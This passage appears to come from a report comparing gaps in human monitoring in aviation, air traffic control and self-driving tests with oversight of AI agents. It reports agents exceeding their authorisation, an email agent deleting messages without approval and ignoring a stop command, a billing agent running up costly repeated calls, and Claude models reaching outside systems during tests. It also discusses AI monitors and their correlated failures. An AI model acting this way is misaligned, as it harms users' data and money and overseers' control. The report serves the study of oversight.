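The experiment with paid testers is better evidence that the reviewer blocks more dangerous commands. To find out whether it also prevents more harm, Anthropic could randomly assign willing users to a mode and count the cases of serious harm in all their sessions.

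### People who check and still miss the defect

People also miss an agent's mistakes for reasons other than habit. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect and failed the supplied checks, and in two it had a defect but passed them. The researchers told participants that the checks covered only basic functions, and participants could read the code, run their own examples and question the agent.

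Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. The table shows the main route to a fix.

| Stage reached | Silent defects, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| The participant checked more than the task required | 65 |
| The checking addressed a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| It produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| The participant recognised the defect | 30 |
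| The participant fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects in different ways. The largest loss came from checks that were too general, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In one task, the agent's code added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds, an error the supplied example did not reveal. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would have immediately seen a nonzero balance.

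Participants who missed a defect rarely suspected it, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 such cases. Participants averaged 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed the defect and 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it, though part of the extra time probably went into the repair.

These results suggest that absence checks that measure activity may be unreliable. Participants spent 62% of the time not typing when they fixed a defect, compared with 43% when they missed one, so software that counted keystrokes could mistake a careful reader for someone who had left. The researchers also recorded eye movements and heart rate, but neither reliably distinguished the people who fixed a defect from those who missed it.

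Feedback may help people fix more silent defects. After participants saw the results of their first three tasks, the share they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Their checks were better targeted, though no more frequent. Practice may explain some of the improvement.

A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came right after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so this is at most a hint.

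Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though both groups were small. Experience with AI agents did not help. The overall rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Participants fixed 8% in the hardest task and 75% in the easiest.

### How long agents run and when users step in

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) includes data on how long Claude Code works before it finishes, it asks a question or the user interrupts it. Half of these stretches lasted less than about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% lasted at least about 25 minutes in October 2025 and more than 45 minutes by January 2026, then became somewhat shorter.

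These figures cover interactive sessions and are already old. In November, Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) described agents that run indefinitely and decide for themselves when to act.

New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that, with experience, users move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

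That is plausible, but the data do not show how often nobody stopped an agent that needed to be stopped. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more correction. Of the interruptions, 32% were to correct the agent or supply missing technical information, and 17% were because it was slow, stuck or doing too much.

The agent also stops on its own, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. Of the stops for which Anthropic lists reasons, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches and only 11% were to get approval or confirmation before acting. An agent left unattended overnight may therefore spend hours waiting for an answer to a design question unrelated to safety.

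Anthropic also had Claude classify nearly a million actions by agents that outside developers had built on its models. Claude judged 0.8% of them irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, the overnight agent's 1,680 actions would include about 13 that a reviewer could not undo in the morning. Most would presumably be harmless, and a coding agent may take fewer irreversible actions than an agent that handles customer email.

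People also have different styles of supervision. Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, had 20 people carry out 400 web tasks with an agent that they could pause or override. The resulting dataset, CowCorpus, shows four patterns:

- Hands-off users rarely stepped in.
- Hands-on users stepped in often, usually late in the task, and alternated with the agent.
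- Collaborative users stepped in earlier and briefly, then handed control back.
- Takeover users stepped in seldom and late, and tended to finish the task themselves.

The researchers chose to sort the 20 people into four groups, so each group is small. The tasks took less than two minutes on average. The patterns do not show which style catches the most mistakes.

Users stepped in to correct errors, help with awkward web pages and enforce preferences they had often failed to mention at the start. Some, for example, did not name a brand of toothpaste until they saw the agent's choices. This limits what a user can achieve by reviewing a plan before leaving, because some instructions occur to people only while they watch.

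Huq and colleagues also trained models to predict when a user would step in, so that the agent could ask the user at those moments. In a small trial, users rated the resulting agent 36.8% more useful. Because the models learn from when people step in, they may not predict when people should. The training data also left out the hands-off users.

### More output than anyone can read

An employee with several agents has to divide their attention among them. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's agents worked six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Anthropic depends on its own agents more than most companies do, so it is an early and perhaps extreme case.

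Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* that agents spent 80% of the time in these sessions waiting for a person. Neely (2026) points out in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)* that this figure includes the hours after employees have gone home. An agent that works for three and a half hours and then waits fourteen hours for its user has spent 80% of the session waiting. Much of the waiting may therefore be ordinary nights, with the agent in a safe state, rather than a sign that employees can't keep up.

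The amount of reading is a more serious problem. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) gives the study's estimates of how long an employee reading 250 words a minute would need to read everything their agents write in a week.

| Department | Hours of reading per week |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
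| Engineering and research | 424 |

An engineer who spent a 40-hour week only reading would get through less than a tenth of the output. Much of it may not need reading, but someone has to decide which parts do, even if no monitor ever takes a break. Tutors who reviewed an AI learning assistant faced the same problem on a smaller scale. When Faas and colleagues gave them a filter for choosing which conversations to read, the tutors found the work more stimulating.

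Anthropic's employees have put more effort into managing agents, which includes writing standing instructions, building monitoring tools and checking output. This work rose from 10% to 22% of their interactive sessions. Some use an agent to sort requests from other agents. One engineer complained that agents ask for trivial help as urgently as they ask for help in an emergency. Alerts that call a monitor back are less useful if the monitor can't tell which ones matter.

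People who take a break from managing agents typically go to a meeting, according to the study. In the vigilance experiment with flashing ovals, rest restored accuracy but a change of task did not, so a meeting may be a poor way to recover.

### Agents that exceed their instructions

Supervision matters more if agents often act without authorisation. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) turned 44 real cases of agents going beyond their users' instructions into 286 test tasks. Each task specified the request, what would count as finishing it, and which actions would exceed the agent's authority. In one, a user asked for help with a programming error and told the agent to consult a forum. The agent used the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code.

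The researchers ran every task with four AI models, at two levels of reasoning effort, in three software frameworks for running agents. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the combination, and higher reasoning effort made almost no difference overall. An AI model judged the runs, and a person who checked 100 of them agreed with 97 of its verdicts on whether the agent had exceeded its authority.

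Zhang and colleagues' tests differ too much from everyday use to support their claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authorisation in one of them. The researchers built the tasks around situations in which agents had gone wrong, put some pressure on the agent in each, and deliberately left the unauthorised action possible. They may also have missed some violations, because they counted only actions they had listed in advance. The tasks had a five-minute limit, so the result is weak evidence about an agent that runs all night.

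Comparisons within the experiment are more reliable. In matched pairs of tasks, agents exceeded their authority more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when given planted malicious instructions (17.6%), so screening for attacks would miss many of the violations. Agents also exceeded their authority in 19.1% of the runs in which they finished the task. A developer who checks in the morning only that the work is done would miss these violations.

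Agents took an unauthorised action in 14.0% of the runs where they asked the user a question before finishing, and in 21.6% of the runs where they didn't. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, framework, reasoning effort and type of task. But the agents chose when to ask, so the questions may not have caused the lower rate. The user was also a simulation that always answered and refused any unauthorised action the agent proposed, which a real user who has gone to bed cannot do.

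## Accidents and incidents while the monitor was away

Accident investigators usually have only one case to study, whereas researchers can test an AI agent thousands of times. But flight recorders and control-room logs often let investigators time a gap in monitoring to the second and see which safeguards failed to cover it.

### Ten minutes behind a locked door

On 24 March 2015, the captain of Germanwings flight 9525 went to the toilet three minutes after the aircraft reached its cruising altitude of 38,000 feet. Within half a minute, the co-pilot set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. He kept the cockpit door locked while people outside called and pounded on it, and the aircraft hit a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. France's air accident investigator, the BEA, reconstructed the flight in *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016).

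On 17 February 2024, a Lufthansa captain flying from Frankfurt to Seville left the cockpit during the cruise to use the toilet. The co-pilot had a seizure 36 seconds after the door closed. The captain eventually got back in and landed in Madrid, and all 205 people on board survived. Spain's Civil Aviation Accident and Incident Investigation Commission published its findings in *Technical report IN-001/2024* (2024).

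The table gives the time since the cockpit door closed, in minutes and seconds.

| Event | Germanwings, 2015 | Lufthansa, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The co-pilot starts the descent or has a seizure | 0:26 | 0:36 |
| An air traffic controller calls and gets no answer | 3:20 | 3:21 |
| Somebody outside first asks to come in | 4:04 | 7:57 |
| The gap ends | 10:39, when the aircraft crashes | 10:34, when the captain enters |

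The two gaps were almost the same length. The outcomes differed because the Germanwings co-pilot had set the autopilot to descend, while the Lufthansa autopilot kept to the planned route.

The autopilot stayed on partly by luck. In the first 46 seconds of his seizure, the Lufthansa co-pilot unintentionally switched off a flight control computer and pressed the right rudder pedal with a force of 488 newtons. A force of about 450 to 500 newtons pushes a pedal far enough to disconnect this aircraft's autopilot. The autopilot corrected a five-degree roll, but it seems to have come close to disconnecting. The Spanish investigators found three other cases in European records from 2019 to 2024 in which a suddenly incapacitated pilot moved the controls. The autopilot disconnected in two of them. Both pilots were in the cockpit each time, so the healthy one took over at once.

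The radio could have served as an absence check on the Lufthansa flight. A controller called three times to pass the aircraft on to the next sector and got no answer. Then another Lufthansa flight called that sector, the controller mistook it for the first, and nobody on the ground raised the alarm.

### Why one safeguard has to cover both

Most safeguards help with only one of these dangers. Better sharing of medical information might have kept the Germanwings co-pilot from flying. Two weeks before the crash, a doctor had diagnosed possible psychosis and recommended hospital treatment, but told neither the airline nor the authorities. But according to Spain's aviation safety agency, no medical examination would have revealed the Lufthansa co-pilot's illness before its first symptoms.

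The cockpit door has the opposite limitation, because the crew can get past an unconscious pilot, but a pilot who wants to crash the aircraft can keep them out. If nobody inside answers, the crew can enter an emergency code, which sounds an alarm in the cockpit and unlocks the door after a delay. A pilot inside can block this with a switch, which is there to keep out a hijacker who has learned the code. The Lufthansa captain entered the emergency code after five ordinary attempts. The co-pilot, who was pale and sweating but could move again, opened the door before the delay ran out.

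Both emergencies require someone in the cockpit who is willing to open the door, and a flight attendant can do that. On the Lufthansa flight, the captain had no reason to suspect a problem for more than seven minutes, and then took over two and a half minutes to get in. A flight attendant in the cockpit could have saved most of that time.

A second person is less reliable against a deliberate act. BEA thought that a flight attendant might unlock the door, and that having company might interrupt a suicidal pilot's thinking. But it also listed two earlier crashes, in Japan in 1982 and Morocco in 1994, in which a captain crashed the aircraft on purpose with the co-pilot beside him. If a trained pilot at the controls could not prevent those crashes, a flight attendant might not either. BEA concluded that a second person would probably make suicide more difficult but could not rule it out.

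BEA also considered a fingerprint lock, a key for the departing pilot to carry, and moving the door to put the toilet on the cockpit side. Any of these might have let the captain back in after either emergency. BEA recommended none of them because they would weaken protection against hijackers or add cost with little or no security benefit. Airlines could put a second person in the cockpit within days, without changing the aircraft, which helps explain why regulators keep returning to that option.

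After the Germanwings crash, EASA first recommended keeping two people in the cockpit at all times, and BEA made eleven recommendations on subjects including mental health assessment, medical confidentiality, pilots' loss of income and peer support. Lufthansa, which owned Germanwings, required a second person in the cockpit for a time but dropped the rule after deciding it did not make flights safer. The Spanish investigators disagreed and asked EASA to have airlines reconsider the risk. EASA cited their report when it restored its recommendation in 2026.

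EASA also cited two earlier cases. In September 2012, a Transavia captain came back from the toilet and could not get into the cockpit because the co-pilot had fallen asleep (AFP, *Pilot locked out of cockpit mid-flight after co-pilot fell asleep*, Emirates 24/7). In November 2013, a LAM Mozambique captain alone in the cockpit most likely crashed the aircraft on purpose, killing all 33 people on board, even though the airline already required a second person in the cockpit (Moores, 2016, *Human tragedy of the LAM Mozambique air crash*).

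### A nap that lasted 75 minutes

Controlled rest can go wrong after the resting pilot wakes up. On an Air Canada night flight from Toronto to Zurich in January 2011, the first officer (co-pilot) began a nap at 00:40. The airline's limit was 40 minutes, but the captain let him sleep longer. He woke at 01:55, when the captain made a routine position report over the radio.

About a minute later, the captain pointed out a US Air Force transport aircraft coming towards them, 1,000 feet below. The first officer mistook the planet Venus for it. When he saw the real aircraft, he thought it was above them and descending, so he pushed the control column forward to avoid a collision. The captain quickly pulled back. Within 46 seconds, the Boeing 767 dropped 400 feet below its assigned altitude, climbed 400 feet above it and levelled off. Fourteen passengers and two flight attendants were injured, and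 seven passengers went to hospital. The seat belt sign was on, but several of the injured passengers had not fastened their belts.

The captain was awake throughout the nap, and the automatic collision warning system had not sounded an alert. The danger arose because a second monitor returned while still suffering from sleep inertia. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Aviation Investigation Report A11F0012* lists four departures from the airline's procedure. The pilots did not tell the cabin crew about the nap, agree on an end time, limit it to 40 minutes or allow the required 15 minutes for recovery.

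The first two omissions made the other two more likely. Under the procedure, the cabin crew should have called at a set time, which would have ended the nap by 01:20. The first officer would then have finished his recovery period at 01:35, twenty minutes before the other aircraft appeared.

The investigators interviewed other Air Canada pilots and found that these mistakes reflected common beliefs. Some thought a nap needed 90 to 120 minutes to do any good. They believed the recovery period was for catching up on the flight, not for becoming fully alert. They knew they had to tell the cabin crew about a nap, but tended to do so only if the pilot staying awake also felt sleepy. They were also reluctant because cabin crew had no right to such naps. The airline's training had consisted of reading out the procedure, without explaining the reasons for its limits.

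A relief pilot could have let the crew sleep properly, and one was on board as a passenger. Air Canada's agreement with its pilots required a third pilot only on flights of more than nine hours. The outbound flight was scheduled to take 7 hours 55 minutes and the return flight 9 hours 5 minutes, so the relief pilot was due to work only on the way back. After the injuries, the captain asked this pilot to help in the cockpit.

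In 2010, the airline's safety database contained no fatigue reports. Pilots had filed five reports about tiredness on evening flights to Europe, but in a separate system for administrative and contract matters, where the safety department would not see them. In four of the five, the pilots asked why there was no relief pilot.

Within two months of the incident, Air Canada told pilots to follow every step of the procedure and to arrange a call from the cabin crew no later than 45 minutes after the briefing. It also began collecting data on how alert its crews were on the Toronto–Zurich route. The call no longer depends on how sleepy the other pilot feels, but the pilots still have to arrange it.

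### One controller for the whole night sky

Two controllers were on the night shift at the Zurich air traffic control centre on 1 July 2002, but only one was working when two aircraft collided above the German town of Überlingen. Once traffic thinned, the second controller would rest in a lounge, usually until morning. The controllers had arranged this among themselves, and managers had tolerated it for years.

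The remaining controller was awake and busy. He had to watch all of Zurich's airspace from one workstation and handle approaches to regional airports from the one next to it, on a different radio frequency. Engineers were also changing the computer system that night. The German accident investigators' report, BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), describes what he lost as a result:

- The radar screen no longer displayed warnings of possible collisions.
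- The system no longer matched new aircraft on the radar to their flight plans automatically.
- The direct phone lines to neighbouring control centres stopped working about twelve minutes before the collision.

An audible warning still worked but gave much less notice. The visual warning would normally have appeared two minutes before the aircraft came within 6.5 nautical miles of each other, but the audible one sounded only once they were that close. From that distance, two jets on a collision course at right angles, each flying at 460 knots, would collide in about 36 seconds.

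The controller noticed the conflict too late to keep the aircraft the required distance apart. He told one of them, a Tupolev carrying passengers to Barcelona, to descend. Its onboard collision avoidance system then advised a climb, while the system on the other aircraft, a Boeing cargo plane, advised a descent. The Tupolev's crew kept following the controller's instruction, so both aircraft descended and collided. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

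Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger on their own radar and repeatedly tried to phone Zurich, but could not get through. Nobody had told them about the work, and the instructions for the Zurich controllers did not mention the phone lines.

Two other people in Zurich could have fetched the controller's colleague from the lounge, even if they could not have directed the traffic themselves. A member of the centre's management stayed near the controller to coordinate with the engineers, and a system manager was also still on duty. Nobody had told the controller what the two were there for, and he thought the system manager had gone home.

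The maintenance was therefore a common cause that weakened several safeguards at once, on a night when the second controller was already missing.

The Boeing's co-pilot was also away briefly. He left for the toilet about a minute before the collision, and the first traffic warning came 12 seconds later. The toilet was at the back of the cockpit, with no locked door in the way, and he was back in his seat with his headset on within 40 seconds of leaving. BFU did not list his absence among the causes of the accident.

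In 2003, ICAO clarified that pilots must follow an onboard collision warning even if a controller tells them to do the opposite. Skyguide, the Swiss company that ran the Zurich centre, accepted that its controller training and safety management had not been working properly, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

### Asleep in the tower and the control room

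Washington National Airport had only one controller in its tower when two airliners arrived shortly after midnight on 23 March 2011. The controller, a supervisor working a fourth consecutive night shift, had fallen asleep and did not answer the radio or the phone for more than 20 minutes. Controllers at a regional radar centre told the pilots that the tower was not responding. The pilots announced their positions over the radio, as they would at an airport without a working tower, and landed safely.

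The US government immediately added a second controller to the airport's night shift. Three weeks later, a controller in Reno, Nevada, slept while a medical flight was trying to land, and the FAA extended the change to more than two dozen other sites that had only one controller at night.

A second person does little good if sleeping on duty is normal for the whole shift. In March 1987, the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after finding that control room staff, including supervisors, had sometimes slept or otherwise neglected their duties over at least five months, particularly at night. No accident had happened. The owner replaced senior managers and retrained the operators, and neither reactor restarted until 1989.

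Peach Bottom had the licensed staff that the rules required, so checking the roster would not have revealed this. The supervisors who should have woken the operators were part of the problem. A second controller was a sensible remedy in Washington, where a lone controller had fallen asleep, but another operator at Peach Bottom might soon have adopted the same habits as the rest.

### The test driver in Tempe

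On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A test driver behind the wheel was supposed to take over if the automation failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the driver had spent about a third of the trip looking away from the road while a television show played on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it.

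The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 100 metres away. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and did not correctly predict her path. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, to prevent sudden stops for false alarms. Uber had also set the Volvo's own emergency braking to be off whenever Uber's software was driving. It relied on the driver, who had little to do for most of the trip, to deal with emergencies and be the main safeguard against the software's mistakes.

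Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to drive and one to record how the system performed. It then had the driver do both jobs. A colleague in the passenger seat would probably have noticed the phone, though that person also had a screen to look at. The car had a camera pointed at the driver, but Uber rarely reviewed the footage. Occasional reviews could at best have identified the habit earlier, while a live warning when the driver looked away for too long could have ended the lapse as it happened.

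The NTSB found that the driver's inattention was the probable cause and that Uber's poor driver supervision and weak risk assessment contributed. Uber stopped testing on public roads. When it resumed in December 2018, it put two people in each car again, monitored the driver's attention in real time and left Volvo's emergency braking on. These changes addressed both the driver's inattention and the software's reliance on the driver, so they were better than just telling drivers to concentrate.

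### Two AI agents that kept going

Public accounts of incidents with AI agents are much less detailed than accident reports. They usually come from the owner or from a company that sells related services, and nobody independent has examined the records.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected the open-source AI agent OpenClaw to her email account. She told it to suggest which messages to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. The agent started deleting messages anyway. From her phone, she told it to stop, but it did not, and she had to run to the computer it was working on. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) quotes her posts about the incident but does not say how long it took her to stop the agent.

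Yue had noticed the problem, knew what to do and had the right to do it, but she had no stop control that worked from where she was. A phone notification would not have helped, since she already knew about the problem.

Her instruction to wait for approval had also failed. The same setup had worked for weeks on a test inbox, but the real inbox was much larger, and the software apparently dropped the instruction when it condensed the messages to fit into the model's working memory. A mail account that let the agent read messages but not delete them would have prevented the deletions even without the instruction.

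When Yue later asked the agent about the instruction, it said it remembered the instruction and had violated it. This reply is weak evidence of what happened, because an AI model can produce a fitting apology after reading a complaint, whether or not the instruction was available to it when it deleted the messages. Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake", and SmarterArticles reports no later change to the software.

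The second agent belonged to an unnamed financial services company. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes the case, which comes from a report by Google Cloud and its security firm Mandiant. The agent corrected accounting discrepancies and could read and change the company's billing databases directly. When a damaged record caused one of its tools to fail, the agent kept trying to fix the record. It made more than 15,000 paid requests to other software in under an hour, which cost about $50,000, and it disrupted live transactions.

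That is more than four requests a second, at roughly $830 a minute. A person who checked every ten minutes could have found about $8,000 lost since the last check. Churchill, whose company runs its own AI agents, recommends a spending and request limit that the system checks before each paid request. A limit of 200 requests would have stopped this agent in under a minute, after it had spent about $670. But a spending limit would not have stopped the agent from changing the wrong account within its first few requests. To prevent that, Churchill recommends letting the agent only propose changes and having a person or a second check apply them.

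Churchill does not say whether anyone was supposed to be watching, who eventually stopped the agent or what the company changed. But both incidents show that an owner may need to stop an agent faster than a person can get back to the keyboard.

### The gaps nobody investigates

These cases show how a gap in monitoring can lead to harm, but not how often it does, because investigators write reports only when something goes wrong. They don't investigate when a captain returns from a toilet break to a healthy colleague, or when a lone controller handles every flight safely through the night.

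Estimating that requires counting harmless gaps as well as harmful ones. The Spanish report on the Lufthansa flight cites a study of US airline pilots that found 39 incapacitations between 1993 and 1998, or 0.045 for every 100,000 flight hours. If both pilots on a flight were equally likely to be affected, the chance of one becoming incapacitated while the other took a ten-minute break would be about 1 in 27 million. With 35 million flights a year worldwide and one such break on each, this would happen about once a year.

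Other figures in the same report suggest how uncertain that estimate is, since the rate depends heavily on what counts as incapacitation and whether anyone reports it. Australian investigators counted about one incapacitation for every 34,000 flights by large airliners. If flights last two hours on average, that is roughly 30 times the American rate. The Australian count includes laser strikes and many stomach illnesses, and a pilot with stomach trouble can usually call for help. In two anonymous surveys, about 30% of airline pilots said they had been incapacitated in flight at some point.

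For the other cases, there isn't even a rough count of how often the monitor was away. Air Canada could not have known how many naps ran over the limit without incident, because its pilots often did not tell the cabin crew they were napping. Uber had footage of its drivers but rarely looked at it. Dramatic AI incidents are probably more likely to be reported, and Yue's became well known partly because her job is to make AI systems behave as intended.

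A long record without harm is weaker evidence than it may seem. With p as the risk of serious harm per gap and n as the number of gaps, the earlier formula exp(−np) gives a 5% chance of no harm when np is 3. So n harmless gaps make a risk above about 3/n unlikely, but are little evidence against smaller risks. Suppose a control centre had left one controller alone every night for five years without a collision. Those 1,825 nights would make a risk above about 1 in 600 per night unlikely. The risk could still be 1 in 1,000, which would mean a collision about every three years on average. Three weeks without harm on a test inbox would be evidence only against a daily risk above about one in seven, and only for an inbox of that size.

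Some gaps in monitoring look harmless but are not. On the flight before the Germanwings crash, the co-pilot was also alone in the cockpit for a time, and the aircraft landed normally. BEA discovered only after the crash that he had used that time to practise the autopilot settings.

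## How far AI oversight can borrow these safeguards

Pilots may nap during the cruise because an airliner on autopilot changes little from one minute to the next. The Lufthansa flight to Seville stayed on its route for ten minutes with nobody in the cockpit fit to fly. An AI agent can do far more in ten minutes. The billing agent in the Google Cloud case made more than four paid requests a second. An agent can also delete a database with a single command after editing files harmlessly all evening.

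An agent's speed is a good reason not to copy the time limits from cockpits. But a developer can create a quiet phase by limiting the agent to actions that somebody can undo. The agent might edit a separate copy of the software, run tests on invented customers and draft emails without sending them. It still works as fast, but its mistakes do no lasting damage before morning, so its speed mainly affects how much the developer has to read. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately.

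Keeping an agent's work reversible is harder than it sounds. Teams often review an agent's changes just before adding them to the main software. Shi and DiFranzo point out that this is too late if the agent's tests have already called an outside service or one of its commands has exposed a password.

The restrictions may also fail. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. Before relying on a restriction, a developer should try a forbidden action from the agent's own account and confirm that it fails.

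Some jobs cannot wait until a human monitor returns in the morning. An agent that answers customers at night is useful only if it sends the replies that night. Its owner could let it confirm opening hours but hold refunds for human review, or could pay people to monitor it overnight.

### One person and many agents

An airliner has two pilots, while one developer may run ten agents. If each agent takes 120 actions an hour, the developer would have to follow one action every three seconds. Foster describes overseeing agents as a problem of allocating attention, whereas conventional software is organised around commands.

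One answer is escalation, in which agents carry on with routine work and call a person for the exceptions. If the ten agents escalated 1% of their actions, the developer would get 12 calls an hour, which would fill the whole hour at five minutes each. At 0.1%, a call would come about every 50 minutes, but more of the dangerous actions might go ahead without a call.

Shi and DiFranzo argue that a handoff to a person is meaningful only if the trigger, the recipient, the evidence and the power to stop the agent are all clear. An overloaded developer mostly loses time if the agents wait safely for an answer, whereas the air traffic controller could not make the aircraft over Überlingen wait.

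Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people can keep overseeing AI well, because "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets and the less the operator knows about the situation when the machine fails. A developer who handles only the exceptions therefore faces the hardest problems with little recent practice.

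They also hypothesise a feedback loop. Developers often train AI models on users' reactions. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training may favour agents that write confident plans that are easy to skim, making the next review even weaker. There is more direct evidence that skills decline, but some of it comes from people's own accounts or from other tasks, such as writing essays with AI. It does not show how quickly a developer would lose the ability to spot a dangerous command.

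Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections to their view:

- People will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions.
- Better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They reply that people need the same attention and judgement to use these tools, and that explanations can be wrong or create too much trust.
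- Better-aligned agents will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that this relies on advances nobody has demonstrated.

The remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose include shifts, enforced breaks and regular work without AI. They would also plant known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them, much as airport X-ray machines insert images of fictitious weapons. A reviewer who misses one could take a break or get more training. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers this way is workplace surveillance, which an employer could misuse.

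### Who should do the checking

Anthropic argues for automated review by comparing it with habitual approval, and its reviewer easily outperformed the 1,053 paid testers. Mitchell and colleagues could accept that result, since they also consider repeated prompts a poor form of oversight. But they would give people fewer and better decisions, for example by having the agent finish a batch of related changes before anyone reviews it. None of the testers reviewed work this way, so the experiment can't show which approach is better.

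The two sides disagree less about overnight work than they appear to. Mitchell and colleagues want people to assess an agent while it runs, but they also recommend limiting what it may do without approval. An agent that prepares a batch within those limits and then waits does not need anyone to stay up.

Shi and DiFranzo want authority, independent checking and repair built in before the agent starts. They follow each action through seven stages: permission, the action, the record of it, a checkpoint, validation, recovery, and a way for affected people to challenge it. If one stage is missing, the others can be ineffective. For example, an airline might be able to restore a cancelled booking, but the passenger may have no way to find out which action to challenge.

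This is the most useful of the three positions for someone about to leave, because most of the work can happen beforehand. But it lacks evidence that agents with all seven stages do less harm.

### Do two AI models fail independently?

Hiring people to watch every agent overnight would cancel much of the saving from using agents, while an automated reviewer costs much less. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models before release, describes using one advanced AI agent to monitor another as typical in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). According to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), AI monitors are now the main oversight of agents inside AI companies, which often build the monitors from their own models.

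Shi and DiFranzo point out that a reviewer that uses a different model from the agent may still rely on the same incomplete record. Giving the reviewer different evidence, such as direct access to the current state of a database, may therefore matter as much as choosing a different model.

Suppose a reviewer misses 11% of harmful actions and a developer adds a second, equally good reviewer. If the two failed independently, together they would miss 1.2%. Under the high dependence that nuclear risk analysts sometimes assume for human checkers, they would miss about 6%. The developer can test which figure is closer by checking how many of the first reviewer's misses the second one catches. The developer would need to repeat the test with new models, since AISI reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

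### Teams of agents and the safety lead

Adding agents can make the result less safe. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. One task was to write software that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection.

The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but it could not do both. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Treating 27 of those and discharging everyone else would cost $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

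With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' software caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's did. That is 16 or 17 more missed patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A developer therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent or from a single team task.

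Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams tended to keep to their own parts of the program. They were less likely to test the whole program, notice that it would harm patients, or fix the problem once they noticed it. For each remedy the researchers tried, the table shows how many more sepsis cases the software caught than the ordinary team's software did, averaged across the models.

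| Arrangement | Improvement over the ordinary team |
|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 points (possibly due to chance) |
| Written safety document | 15.2 points |
| Named safety lead | 26.4 points |
| Safety document and safety lead | 31.8 points |
| One agent working alone | 24.1 points |

The safety lead, one of the eight programmers, was responsible for the safety of the finished program and could change any file. Making every programmer responsible for safety did not close the gap, and neither did having agents review one another's work, even when they were told to look for safety problems. This is further reason to doubt a reviewer that uses the same model as the agent, though these reviewers assessed finished pieces of software and did not block individual commands.

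When the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it, the single agent's advantage over the team fell from 24 points to 4. That supports their explanation but does not prove it, because agents that were more cautious for some other reason might also have tested more. The explanation fitted the news task less well. All the models came from Anthropic, and the main tasks forced a choice between two goals, which most everyday work would not do.

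What happened in Zurich is still consistent with a named lead being useful, since nobody had told the lone controller what the two other people on site were there for. A developer who leaves a team of agents running should name one as safety lead and write down the safety requirements. The lead should work under the same restrictions as the others. It runs on the same model, so it could make the same mistakes, and wider access would make the consequences more serious.

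### METR's doubts about Anthropic's monitoring

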